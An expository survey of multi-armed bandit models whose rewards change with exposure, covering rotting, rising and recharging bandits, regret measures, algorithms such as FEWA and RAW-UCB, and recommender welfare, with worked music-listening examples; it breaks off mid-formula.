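# Satiation, rotting and recharging bandits: models of preferences that change with exposure

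## Rewards that depend on what was shown before

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a decision-maker picks one option from a fixed list, receives a reward, and learns nothing about what the other options would have given. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. Thompson proposed the model in 1933 for drug trials, where every treatment a doctor gives is also a test of that treatment. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists later uses, including web search, pricing and film recommendation.

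The basic model assumes that an option's average reward stays the same however often it is chosen. This assumption suits slot machines but describes people rather poorly. A listener tires of a song by its tenth play, and an advertisement loses its effect on someone who has seen it all week, while an unfamiliar style of music may grow on a person. A group of newer models therefore lets the reward depend on what the system showed before. The reward may fall or grow with each showing, recover with rest, or change because the person's tastes have changed. A system built on such a model can plan for how people will adapt, but whether it protects them or exploits their adaptation is a separate and harder question.

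### The ordinary bandit

Suppose a music service plays one song at a time to one listener, choosing each song's genre from jazz, folk and techno. Each genre is an arm, the field's word for an option. Each song is a round, and the horizon, T, is the number of rounds over which the service adds up its reward. The reward is 1 if the listener finishes the song and 0 if she skips it. She finishes 60% of jazz songs, 50% of folk songs and 30% of techno songs. These are the arms' expected rewards, which the service does not know. A policy is a rule for choosing an arm given what has happened so far, such as "always play folk" or "stay with a genre until she skips a song, then move on to the next genre".

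A service that knew the three percentages would play jazz. One that does not know them must spend some rounds learning about them (exploration) and others using what it has learned (exploitation), and exploring may mean playing worse music in that round. The greedy policy always chooses the arm with the highest expected reward in the current round. When the service has only estimates, it chooses the arm with the best average so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) introduces deliberate exploration because that rule fails.

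Suppose the service tries each genre once, and the listener finishes the folk song but skips the other two. Folk then has an average of 1, and jazz and techno have averages of 0. The folk average will stay above zero however many folk songs she skips afterwards, so the service never plays jazz again. With the percentages above, the probability of this unlucky start is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14.

Slivkins describes several remedies. The service can try every arm equally often in a block of rounds at the start, or it can occasionally pick an arm at random. A subtler method, called optimism under uncertainty, adds a margin to each arm's average and chooses the arm with the highest sum. The margin is wide when the service has tried the arm only a few times and shrinks with more trials, so the service returns to arms it has neglected. All of these methods assume that trying an arm doesn't change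 it. That assumption fails if every jazz song also makes the listener a little more tired of jazz, because each trial then lowers the enjoyment the service is trying to measure.

Policies are usually judged by their regret, the expected reward they lose compared with some ideal. In the basic model the ideal is to play the best arm in every round, so regret equals μ\*T minus the sum of the expected rewards of the chosen arms, where μ\* is the expected reward of the best arm. Over 100 rounds, playing only jazz would bring 60 finished songs on average. A service that spent 20 of those rounds on folk and 10 on techno would have a regret of 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 5 finished songs.

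### What to compare a policy with

Now suppose the listener tires of a genre as she hears more of it. Her chance of finishing a jazz song is 0.9 the first time, then 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. For folk, the chances are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The horizon is four rounds, and a break from a genre does not restore her interest. Playing four jazz songs gives an expected 2.4 finished songs, and playing four folk songs gives 2.0. Playing jazz, folk, jazz, folk gives 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.0. No other plan does better, because this one uses the four highest probabilities.

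Regret against the best single arm compares a policy's total reward with the highest total from repeating one arm throughout. By this measure, the jazz-only service has a regret of zero, even though it earns a fifth less than the best possible total, and the alternating service has a regret of −0.6. Regret against the best sequence compares a policy's total with the highest total from any order of choices. If J(π, T) is the expected total reward of policy π over T rounds, and J\*(T) is the highest value that any policy reaches, this regret is J\*(T) − J(π, T). The jazz-only service then has a regret of 0.6, and the alternating service has a regret of zero.

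From here on, "regret" without a qualifier means regret against the best sequence. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, use this measure for arms that wear out, because the best policy then moves from arm to arm. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) define the ideal chooser as one that knows the noise-free value of every arm, including future values. They note that this ideal is harder to match than the best fixed arm.

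The standard definition of regret can also mislead because it changes the choice in each round but leaves the earlier history as it was. The jazz-only service has never played any folk, so a folk song would have earned 0.8 in each of the four rounds, for a total of 3.2. No order of songs can earn 3.2, and a listener who actually heard four folk songs would finish 2.0 of them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, interpret this comparison as one where the environment reacts to the choices the player made, while the player secretly makes other choices. They also show that an algorithm can stop its regret from growing by finding an action after which every option gives the lowest possible reward, and repeating it. Its own reward collapses, but so does the reward of every alternative. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that this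 kind of regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the player.

Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which lets the environment respond to the alternative sequence from the first round on. This definition still requires specifying which alternative sequences to compare against. Arora and colleagues begin with sequences that repeat a single arm, whereas Levine and colleagues use the same term for a comparison with the best of all sequences, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which comparison a paper makes.

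### States and planning

When showing an item changes later rewards, a service must work out the best sequence of items even if it knows all the model's parameters in advance. Such problems are usually described as Markov decision processes, in which a state summarizes everything about the past that matters for the future. In each state, the decision-maker chooses an action, which yields a reward and leads to a new state according to a fixed rule, called the transition, that may involve chance.

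In the example of the tiring listener, the state is the number of jazz songs and the number of folk songs she has heard. The greedy policy finds the best order there, but it may not in other cases. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* that it can be better to let the current favourite recover further before playing it again. They also separate two tasks that tend to be combined in the ordinary bandit problem. Planning means finding a good sequence when the way responses change is known. Learning means estimating those changes from noisy responses, possibly without observing the state.

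A model could use the whole recent history as its state, but Arora and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With ten genres and a memory of six songs, there are already a million possible histories. Modellers therefore replace the history with a short summary, and families of models differ mainly in the summary they use.

### Rested and restless arms

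The choice of summary comes after deciding what makes an arm change. A rested arm changes only when the system chooses it, while a restless arm changes with time, whether the system chooses it or not. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) lets an arm's expected reward depend on the current round t and on the number n of times the system has chosen the arm. The expected reward depends only on n for a rested arm and only on t for a restless one. Seznec and colleagues give the examples of a listener who grows bored with a genre because the service keeps recommending it (rested) and content that becomes outdated regardless of what anyone does with it (restless).

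A rested arm keeps its value while the service plays other arms, but a restless arm that is losing value has to be used before that value is gone. A service with one of each may therefore do well to play the restless arm even while the rested arm gives a higher reward. Whether it should depends on how much the rested arm's reward will fall with later plays, which the service cannot know in advance.

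"Rested" and "restless" also have an older, wider sense, which still causes some confusion. In *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits*, Tekin and Liu (2011) give each arm a state that changes at random. A rested arm's state can change only when someone plays the arm. A restless arm's state may also change between plays, possibly by a different law from the one that governs it during play. An arm that recovers while idle is restless in this wider sense. In the narrow sense it is neither rested nor restless, because it changes between plays but its value depends on when the system last chose it, not only on the date.

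### The families of models

The table sets out the main families by the summary of the past that each one uses.

| Family | What the expected reward depends on | Direction of change | Does rest reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | The arm alone | None | Nothing to reverse |
| Rotting bandit (rested) | Number of times the system has shown the arm | Down, or level, with each showing | No |
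| Rising bandit (rested) | Number of times the system has shown the arm | Up, or level, with each showing | No |
| Recharging bandit | Time since the last showing | Low just after a showing, higher as the wait grows | Yes |
| Satiation model | A level that each showing raises and rest lowers | Down as the level builds up | Yes, by degrees |
| Model of changing tastes | The person's present tastes, which showings can alter | Up or down | Not in general |

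Definitions vary a little within each family. Metelli and colleagues call rewards "rising" only if they grow by smaller and smaller steps, while *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) requires only that they never fall as an arm is played more. In *Recharging Bandits*, Immorlica assumes that an arm's expected reward grows with the time since its last play, also by smaller and smaller steps, while *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) requires only that a longer wait never lowers it. Among models that give each arm a level or state, *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) uses a very general form, in which the expected reward is some function of the arm's fixed parameters and current state. The decision-maker knows neither the parameters nor the starting state.

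An example with two listeners shows how the models differ. Ana and Ben start with the same tastes. Ana hears jazz in rounds 1, 2 and 3, Ben hears it only in round 3, and neither hears it again before round 10. In a rotting bandit, Ana's expected response in round 10 is lower than Ben's or equal to it, because she has heard more jazz, and waiting longer will not change that. In a recharging bandit, their expected responses are the same, because seven rounds have passed since each last heard jazz. In a satiation model, Ana is more satiated than Ben in round 4, but most of the gap has closed by round 10 if satiation fades reasonably fast. In a model of changing tastes, Ana's response depends on whether hearing three songs in a row changed what she likes, which can't be determined from the number of rounds that have passed.

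A common simplification in this work, noted in *Influential Bandits* (2025) for rotting and rising models, is that each arm's state depends only on that arm's own history, so techno can wear out without affecting house music. In that paper's model, and in the graph-triggered bandits of *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024), choosing one arm can alter the others. This is more realistic for genres, which overlap, but the service then has more to estimate.

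### Satiation, changed tastes and welfare

Satiation is a fall in response after repeated exposure, and it fades with rest. In an example from Leqi and colleagues, a person served pizza at lunch may enjoy it less at dinner, but that doesn't mean she has stopped liking pizza. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that outlasts the exposure that caused it. It can go in either direction, so someone may acquire a taste for free jazz or permanently lose a taste for pop.

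Two effects from psychology are relevant to both satiation and preference shift. Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, and the mere-exposure effect is an increase in liking that comes from repeated exposure alone. Neither definition includes how long the change lasts, so neither effect corresponds neatly to satiation or preference shift.

A break from jazz can, in principle, distinguish satiation from a change in taste. Suppose the listener has begun to skip jazz, and the service plays her none for a month before trying again. If she finishes jazz songs at her old rate, she was sated. If the rate settles somewhere else, her taste has probably changed. The test is imperfect because a month may be too short for a slow recovery, and the music the service played instead may have had its own effects. Without a break, falling responses fit both explanations equally well.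 A rotting bandit fitted to those responses would predict that she never returns to jazz, but only because the model does not allow for recovery.

The distinction between satiation and a preference shift matters because satiation doesn't change the standard for judging the service. A sated listener still has the same preferences, so we can use them to judge whether the service gave her a good week of music. After a preference shift, the answer may depend on whether we use her earlier or later preferences. The service may also benefit from the shift itself, if it makes her easier to please or slower to leave.

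The reward in a bandit model is whatever the system measures and adds up, which is distinct from the person's welfare, or how well things go for them, however one defines that. Slivkins lists typical choices of reward: clicks for a news site, advertising revenue for a site that shows ads, and, for a recommender, whether the user follows the recommendation. Leqi and colleagues note that developers can seldom observe preferences directly, so they typically train recommenders on purchases, ratings or clicks. These data depend on what the current recommender showed, and they over-represent people with strong opinions, who are more likely to write reviews. Even a perfect record of behaviour would not fully measure welfare. For example, a song that plays to the end in an empty room counts as finished, though nobody heard it.

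A policy with zero regret has obtained as many finished songs as any policy could, but that doesn't show that the listener is better off. Finished songs and the listener's benefit diverge most easily when responses grow with exposure. If a listener finishes a larger share of a genre's songs each week, she may have found a lasting pleasure or slid into a habit she would rather be rid of, and a rising bandit would represent both cases with the same rewards.

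## Rewards that fall or rise with each showing

The simplest way to make an arm's reward depend on the past is to let it vary with the number of times the system has shown that arm. Let μᵢ(n) be the expected reward from arm i the nth time the system shows it. In a rotting bandit, μᵢ(n) never increases with n. It may fall slightly with each showing, or stay level for a thousand showings and then drop sharply. In a rising bandit, μᵢ(n) never decreases with n.

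Levine and colleagues named the rotting bandit with advertisements and news articles in mind, citing a 2009 study by Agarwal, Chen and Elango in which the click rates of articles fell with exposure. In *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (2016), Heidari, Kearns and Roth were thinking of people paid to do small tasks online. A worker who transcribes licence plates is competent from the start and gets bored, while one who traces neurons in brain images improves with practice.

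A rotting bandit, whose rewards fall with each showing, is about as easy to learn as an ordinary bandit, but a rising bandit, whose rewards grow with each showing, can be impossible to learn. Their best policies also differ sharply, even when the system knows every reward curve in advance.

### The best policy when responses fall

In a rotting bandit with known curves, the greedy policy is optimal. We can list each arm's expected rewards in a column, with the first showing at the top. A policy must take each column from the top down, and over T rounds it collects T numbers, so its total can't exceed the sum of the T largest numbers across all columns. Since no column increases on the way down, the largest remaining number is always at the top of some column. The greedy policy takes that number each round, so after T rounds it has reached the maximum total.

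Suppose arm A gives rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1 on successive plays, arm B gives 8, 6, 5 and 3, and there are four rounds. The greedy policy takes 10 from A, 8 from B, 7 from A and 6 from B, for a total of 31. Playing either arm alone gives 22, and playing either arm three times and the other once gives 29.

Levine and colleagues prove the result with an exchange argument. They start with any plan that departs from the greedy policy, insert the greedy choice at the first departure, push the later choices back by one round and drop the last one. The inserted reward is at least as large as the dropped one, so the total does not fall, and repeating the step turns the plan into the greedy policy. The proof works for every horizon, so the service doesn't need to know how long the listener will stay.

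Both arguments require that playing one arm doesn't change the rewards of the others. The graph-triggered bandits mentioned earlier drop this requirement. A graph links arms that affect each other, and playing an arm also moves its neighbours along their reward curves. Suppose jazz-rock overlaps with jazz and with rock, but jazz and rock don't overlap with each other. Jazz-rock would now earn 10, and jazz and rock would earn 9 each. Any genre drops to 1 once the service has played it or a genre that overlaps with it. Over two rounds, the greedy policy plays jazz-rock first, which leaves all three genres at 1, and earns 11 in total. Playing jazz and then rock earns 18. The model is an ordinary rested bandit when no arms are linked. When every pair is linked, each round moves all the arms along their curves, as in a restless bandit, and the greedy policy is optimal again.

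### Learning the curves without noise

A service can do very well without knowing the reward curves if it observes each expected reward exactly. Heidari and colleagues propose playing every arm once and then always playing the arm whose latest reward was highest.

In the example above, this rule plays A, B, A, B and earns 31, the best possible total. It makes its first mistake in round five. The latest rewards are 7 from A and 6 from B, so it plays A again and gets 4, when B would have given 5. Its regret rises from 0 to 1. In round six it plays B and gets the 5, which brings its total to 40, again the best possible, and its regret back to 0.

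The rule detects a drop only by playing an arm once too often, and it makes at most one such play per arm. With rewards between 0 and 1, its regret never exceeds the number of arms, however long the horizon. Heidari and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better. For example, n arms might all give a reward of 1 on the first play, after which one arm, chosen at random, keeps giving 1 and the rest give 0. Only a second play can tell them apart, so a learner will waste (n − 1)/2 plays on average before it finds the good arm.

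### Old samples mislead and recent ones are few

A listener either finishes a song or skips it, and one such response gives little information about how likely they are to finish it. In an ordinary bandit, the service can average all the responses it has, and the average becomes more accurate as responses accumulate. That average tends to be too high in a rotting bandit, because the older responses date from when the listener was more likely to finish the song.

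Suppose a listener has a 0.90 probability of finishing her first jazz song, and that probability falls by 0.01 with every jazz song she hears. After 50 songs, her chance of finishing the next one is 0.40. The table shows the expected results of estimating that chance by averaging her latest responses.

| Songs averaged | Expected average | Excess over the true 0.40 | Standard error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
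| Last 5 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Last 20 | 0.505 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| All 50 | 0.655 | 0.255 | 0.06 |

An estimate from a short window is nearly right on average but very noisy. Lengthening the window reduces the noise but makes the estimate less accurate on average. The best length depends on how fast the curve is falling, which the service doesn't know.

Levine and colleagues use one window length, M, for the whole run. Their algorithm, the Sliding-Window Average (SWA), first plays each of the K arms M times. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average reward over its last M plays.

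A large M lengthens the opening phase, which takes KM rounds and may waste most of them. It also lets an arm that collapses later keep a high average for up to M further plays. But a small M makes the averages unreliable. Noise shifts an average of M rewards by roughly 1/√M, and the service may lose about that much in each of the T rounds. The two losses, KM and T/√M, are equal when M is (T/K)^(2/3). Both are then K^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the proven upper bound on SWA's regret is of this order, apart from a logarithmic factor. When the horizon is unknown, a version called wSWA runs SWA with a horizon of 1 round, then 2, then 4 and so on, starting afresh each time.

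Levine and colleagues tested wSWA in simulations of 30,000 rounds, each repeated 100 times. In the simplest simulation, one arm had an average reward of 0.5 throughout, and the other averaged 1 for its first 7,500 plays and 0.4 afterwards. wSWA had lower regret than each of three standard algorithms in all 100 runs. In two further tests, with ten arms that declined in steps, it beat each of them in at least 97 of 100 runs. The three algorithms were weak benchmarks for this task, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody had yet designed an algorithm for noisy rotting arms of unknown shape. One was designed for rewards that never change, and the other two for rewards that change with time. Algorithms designed for change over time keep returning to bad arms in case they have improved, but a rested arm cannot improve while it is not being played.

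The service can do much better if it knows what shapes the decline might take. Suppose it has a short list of possible curves, all falling towards zero, and each arm follows one of them. It can add up the rewards an arm has given so far, compare the sum with what each curve would have produced, and adopt the closest curve. Levine and colleagues prove that, if the curves differ enough for the service to tell them apart in time, the expected regret of this method shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The method also outperformed wSWA in all 100 runs of their test. However, a service rarely has such a list for its listeners, so most later work assumes only that the curves never rise.

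### Letting the window adapt

The rate K^(1/3)T^(2/3) is worse than the √(KT) that good algorithms achieve in ordinary bandits. With ten arms and 30,000 rounds, the rates are about 2,080 and 550 respectively. Levine and colleagues had proved a guarantee only for their own algorithm, so the gap might have come from the problem itself or from the algorithm's fixed window.

*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced FEWA, short for "filtering on expanding window average", an algorithm that compares arms by their average recent reward over windows of increasing length. Each round, FEWA first compares the latest reward from each arm. It removes any arm that falls short of the best by more than a set margin, which is wide because single rewards are noisy. It then compares the averages of the last two rewards from the remaining arms,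 with a narrower margin, then the last three, and so on. When the window covers the whole history of one of the remaining arms, FEWA plays that arm.

Starting with short windows lets the algorithm drop an arm that has just collapsed before its good early record can rescue it. The long windows catch arms that are only slightly worse, which short windows cannot distinguish from noise. If L is the largest drop between two consecutive plays of an arm and σ measures the noise, the expected regret is at most

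13σ(√(KT) + K)√(log T) + 2KL.

The first term comes from the noise, and the second, which doesn't grow with the horizon, comes from the rotting. An ordinary bandit is a rotting bandit with flat curves, so no algorithm can have worst-case regret below the order of √(KT). Rotting therefore adds at most a logarithmic factor to the worst-case regret.

The practical gain is smaller than the rates suggest. For ten arms, 30,000 rounds, rewards of at most 1 and a noise variance of 0.2, the full formulas guarantee a regret below about 12,800 for SWA and 10,400 for FEWA. Both bounds are far above the regret seen in simulations, and FEWA's better rate lowers the guarantee by a large amount only over much longer horizons. In the simulations of Seznec and colleagues, FEWA's main advantage was that it did well for nearly all sizes of drop without being given the size, whereas no single setting of wSWA's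 window worked well for both small and large drops. But they ran FEWA with much narrower margins than their proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested. FEWA was also slow, taking 2,271 seconds on a test with ten arms, against one second for wSWA. A faster variant took seven seconds and had 22% more regret.

In their 2020 paper, Seznec and colleagues replaced the filter with a simpler rule, the Rotting Adaptive Window Upper Confidence Bound (RAW-UCB). Because the curve never rises, any average of past rewards is, apart from noise, at least as high as the next reward. Adding a margin for noise gives an upper limit on the next reward that very probably holds. For each arm, RAW-UCB computes this limit for every window length and keeps the lowest, which is the most informative. It then plays the arm whose limit is highest.

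The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of songs in the window, so suppose it is 1/√h for a window of h songs. For the listener in the table, the limits are then about 0.88 for the last five songs, 0.73 for the last 20 and 0.80 for all 50. RAW-UCB would use the window of 20 because it has the lowest limit, and it doesn't need the rate at which her interest is falling as an input. It would choose a shorter window if her interest fell more steeply, and the whole history if her interest stayed flat.

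RAW-UCB has the same order of regret as FEWA with better constants, and it is near-optimal for restless arms that decline with time. It works without advance information about whether the arms are rested or restless, as long as they are all of the same kind. Seznec and colleagues show that if one arm is rested and another restless, every learning algorithm has a regret of at least about T/8 on some problem, even without noise.

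The researchers also tested RAW-UCB on click records from Yahoo!'s front page, which cover 45 million users over ten days in May 2009. Articles' click rates tended to fall between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Eastern time. The researchers estimated each article's click rate through the night and simulated readers who clicked at those rates. RAW-UCB consistently had less regret than FEWA. It performed about as well as an algorithm that looks for sudden changes, which must be given the horizon in advance. The test shows that RAW-UCB can handle declines that were not designed to fit the theory. The rates fell with the hour, probably because people read less news at night, so the test is not evidence that readers tire of articles.

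### An unlimited supply of new arms

A music catalogue holds more songs than anyone will ever hear. If each song is an arm and there are more arms than rounds, √(KT) is larger than T, and a regret bound of that size guarantees nothing. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, therefore assume infinitely many arms. A new arm's expected reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each play lowers it by at most ϱ. They measure regret against a reward of 1 in every round, because some unplayed arm always has an expected reward close to 1.

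Rotting does make learning harder when the supply of arms is unlimited. The learner must keep searching for replacements as arms wear out, while the standard of comparison stays at 1. With a fixed set of arms, that standard falls, because the best policy wears out the same arms as the learner.

A rough calculation shows how much reward this loses. Suppose the service accepts only arms within δ of the top. It will try about 1/δ new arms before it finds one, and most of these tries lose a substantial part of a round's reward. The arm it finds lasts for about δ/ϱ plays before it has lost another δ. Per round, the service therefore loses about δ from playing slightly imperfect arms and about ϱ/δ² from searching. The two losses are equal when δ = ϱ^(1/3), which gives a total regret of order ϱ^(1/3)T. Kim and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this order when ϱ is larger than T^(−3/2).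 Below that level, rotting is too slow to affect the order of the regret, which is √T, the same as for arms that never change. Over 10,000 rounds with ϱ = 0.001, the regret is on the order of 1,000, compared with 100 without rotting.

By the same reasoning, the policy plays one arm for as long as an optimistic estimate of its reward stays above 1 − δ, then discards it for good and tries a new one. This requires knowing ϱ. A second version does not, but its guarantee is never better than the order of T^(3/4), even if the arms hardly rot.

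A cap on each single drop also rules out cases where a listener suddenly can't stand a song. In *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints*, Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2024) instead limit either the sum of all drops, V, or the number of drops, S. They choose the averaging window much as RAW-UCB does. When V is limited, the regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), or √T if that is larger. When S is limited, it is of order √(ST), or the sum of the drops if that is larger. Both results assume that starting rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in that case they match the best possible regret up to logarithmic factors. When good arms are rarer, finding one takes more tries and the regret grows faster.

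An unlimited supply of arms is realistic if the listener tires of individual songs, because a large catalogue provides fresh ones. If she tires of a whole genre, such as jazz, she is already tired of a new jazz song when it first plays, so the service has only as many arms as there are genres.

### The best policy when responses grow

Now suppose arm A always gives a reward of 5, while arm B gives 1 on the first play, 2 on the second and so on up to 10, where it stays. Over four rounds, playing only A yields 20 and playing only B yields 10. Over nine rounds they tie at 45, and over 20 rounds A yields 100 and B yields 155. The greedy policy plays A in every round, because B's next reward stays at 1 until B is played. Knowing both curves perfectly would not help, because the policy considers only the next reward.

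Mixing the arms doesn't help either. Over nine rounds, four plays of A and five of B give 20 + 15 = 35, ten less than either arm alone. Heidari and colleagues prove that in any rising bandit with known curves, some single arm does at least as well as every mixture. In a plan that uses two arms, every play of the arm with the lower last reward gives at most that reward, because rewards never fall with more plays. Replacing all these plays with extra plays of the other arm never lowers the total, since each extra play gives at least the other arm's last reward before the swap, which is equal or higher. Repeating the swap leaves a plan with only one arm.

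The proof does not show which arm to play, and the answer can change with the horizon. In the example, it is A for a listener who will leave after five songs and B for one who will stay for 20. A service with rising arms therefore has to know or guess how long people will stay before it can decide whether to accept low rewards at first. The best policy in a rotting bandit does not require this forecast.

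### What makes a rising arm learnable

In a rotting bandit, an arm's expected reward never rises with play, so a service can drop a bad arm because playing it more won't improve it. In a rising bandit, the expected reward can grow with play but never falls, so an arm that looks bad now may become the best one later. The service may have to play it many times to find out.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 5, while arm B gives 1 for its first 100 plays and then either stays at 1 or jumps to 10. The horizon is 1,000 rounds. If B never improves, testing it for 100 plays loses 100 × 4 = 400. If B does jump, playing only A earns 5,000 when playing only B would have earned 100 + 9,000 = 9,100, a loss of 4,100. The first 100 plays of B look the same in both cases. If the horizon is longer and the possible jump comes proportionally later, the loss from a wrong guess grows in proportion to the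 horizon.

Metelli and colleagues formalized this dilemma by proving that, even if no arm can improve by more than γ from one play to the next, there are problems with two arms and no noise on which every learning policy has a regret of at least about γT/12. The average loss per round therefore does not shrink to zero, however long the service learns. This settled a question that Heidari and colleagues had left open.

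Both groups therefore assume that the curves are concave, which means that each improvement is no larger than the one before. A flat stretch then shows that an arm has finished improving, and no future improvement can be larger than the most recent one. B in the first example meets this condition, because it improves by 1 each time until it stops improving.

Heidari and colleagues' method for rewards without noise uses these limits to eliminate arms. It plays all the remaining arms in turn and computes two totals for each. The pessimistic total is what the arm would yield if it never improved again, and the optimistic total is what it would yield if it kept improving at its latest rate until it reached the highest possible reward. The method eliminates an arm once its optimistic total falls below another arm's pessimistic total.

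Suppose the first example has a horizon of 20 rounds and a highest possible reward of 10. After two plays of each arm, A's reward has not risen, so it never will, and A would certainly yield 100 over the full horizon. B would yield between 39 and 155, so either arm could still be better. After six plays of each, B has yielded 21, and at 6 a round it would yield 84 more in the other 14 rounds. B's total would therefore be at least 105, more than A's 100, so the service drops A and plays B for the remaining eight rounds. It finishes with 125, losing 30 to learning, since B alone would have yielded 155.

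The regret of this method is at most the number of arms multiplied by the number of plays needed to separate the best arm from the rest. In general, no algorithm can avoid regret of that order. Heidari and colleagues describe a set of arms that improve identically until they reach half the maximum, when one keeps rising and the others stop. A learner has to play one arm after another up to the halfway point to see which one continues.

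For any fixed set of concave curves, the regret per round still goes to zero as the horizon grows, because every curve eventually flattens. This result is less useful when the curves take as long to separate as the listener stays. In *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, Blum and Ravichandran prove that for any learner, even one that randomizes its choices, there are concave curves on which its total reward falls short of the best possible total by a factor that grows with the number of arms. A service that tries to build a listener's interest in many genres at once can therefore run out of time before any of them yields much reward.

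Metelli and colleagues use optimism instead of elimination. In round t, their algorithm R-ed-UCB estimates the reward each arm would give by now if the service had played it in every round so far. It takes the arm's latest reward and adds its latest improvement once for every round in which the service played something else. Because the reward curve is concave, this estimate is never too low. The algorithm plays the arm with the highest estimate. If an arm was still improving when it was last played, its estimate rises each round until the service plays it again.

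How much regret this causes depends on how quickly the curves flatten, and slower flattening gives a weaker bound. Without noise, the regret is at most 2K + KT^q·Υ for any q between 0 and 1. Here Υ is the sum, for n from 1 to about T/K, of the q-th power of the largest improvement any arm makes at its nth play. If these improvements shrink at least as fast as 1/n², setting q to 1/2 makes Υ grow only logarithmically, and the regret is at most of order K√T·log T.

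Noise makes the problem harder because each improvement is a difference between two uncertain numbers, and the algorithm projects that difference far into the future. Under favourable conditions on the curves, Metelli and colleagues obtain a regret of order T^(2/3) up to logarithms. In a rotting bandit, regret of order √T is possible without any condition on the shape of the curves. More recent work on rising arms with linear drift assumes that an arm's expected reward follows a straight line, so early plays reveal the whole curve, apart from noise.

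It is unclear how well any of these shapes describes people's tastes. Heidari and colleagues defend concavity with laboratory studies of human learning, where practice brings smaller and smaller gains, but those studies are evidence about skill. A liking for difficult music might instead stay flat for weeks and then grow quickly once the listener begins to hear its structure. The elimination method would treat the flat weeks as a sign that the liking had stopped growing.

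### Variety or concentration

Whether responses rise or fall with repetition largely determines how a well-informed system spreads its choices. Suppose there are four rounds and two genres, each of which yields rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 over successive plays. Splitting the rounds evenly gives a total of 14, and playing one genre throughout gives 10. If the rewards for each genre are 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, an even split gives 6 and a single genre still gives 10. With the same goal of finished songs, the system therefore mixes genres when rewards fall and repeats one genre when they rise.

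When rewards fall with each showing, the best policy mixes genres only if their reward curves overlap. If the rewards for jazz are 10, 9, 8 and 7 and folk starts at 6, the best policy for four rounds is to play only jazz. Over longer periods, the best policy plays the arms it uses until their rewards have fallen to roughly the same level, so a genre that wears out slowly gets more plays than one that wears out fast. It adds variety only to avoid the lower rewards from repetition. When rewards rise with each showing, playing some single arm in every round is always optimal, even when several are almost equally good and the listener might have come to enjoy any of them.

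A service that assumes the wrong direction can make serious mistakes. Under a rotting model, the weak first responses to an unfamiliar genre are the most it will ever earn, so a learner built on that model soon drops it. Under a rising model, strong first responses are a minimum, so the learner overrates a song that the listener is about to tire of. Many songs probably grow on a listener for the first few plays and bore her later. Heidari and colleagues left curves that rise and then fall as an open problem, and noted that simply combining their two algorithms doesn't solve it.

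In both models, an arm's expected reward depends only on how many times the system has played it, so rest doesn't restore the reward and the order of the plays doesn't change the total. In the example with rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1 from A and 8, 6, 5 and 3 from B, the sequences A, A, B, B and A, B, A, B both earn 31. A service can use rotting and rising bandits to decide how much of each genre to play, but not how to space the songs, which matters when a rest can restore the listener's interest.

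## Rewards that recover with rest

In a recharging bandit, the expected reward from arm i is rᵢ(g) when the system last chose that arm g rounds ago. The number g is the arm's gap, and a gap of one means that the system is choosing the arm twice in a row. Immorlica and Kleinberg, who introduced the model in 2018, assume that rᵢ is concave and never falls as the gap grows. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) points out that the concavity starts from rᵢ(0) = 0, so the reward after a gap of two is at most double the reward after a gap of one.

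The greedy policy is optimal for rotting arms, but it can fail when rewards recover with rest, because playing the best arm now cuts short a rest that would have raised its reward.

### One arm that needs rest and one that does not

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 6 after a gap of one, 10 after a gap of two and 12 after a gap of three or more, while arm B always gives 5. A's reward rises by 6, 4, 2 and then 0 as the gap grows, so it is a concave function of the gap.

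Just after playing A, the system can get 6 from A or 5 from B. The greedy policy plays A again, faces the same choice in the next round, and never stops playing A. Other repeating schedules do better:

| Repeating schedule | Rewards in one cycle | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| A, A, B | 10, 6, 5 | 7 |
| A, B | 10, 5 | 7.5 |
| A, B, A, B, B | 12, 5, 10, 5, 5 | 7.4 |
| A, B, B | 12, 5, 5 | 7.33 |
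| A, B, B, B | 12, 5, 5, 5 | 6.75 |

Alternating gives the highest average in the table, although A never reaches its full reward of 12. To prove that no other schedule beats it, we can first choose how often to play each arm, then suppose that the plays are evenly spaced.

Let x be the fraction of rounds in which the system plays A. The average gap between plays of A is then 1/x. Because the curve is concave, uneven gaps never earn more than even ones with the same average. Gaps of one and three, for example, pay 6 + 12 = 18, while two gaps of two pay 20. The average reward per round is therefore at most

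x·r_A(1/x) + 5(1 − x),

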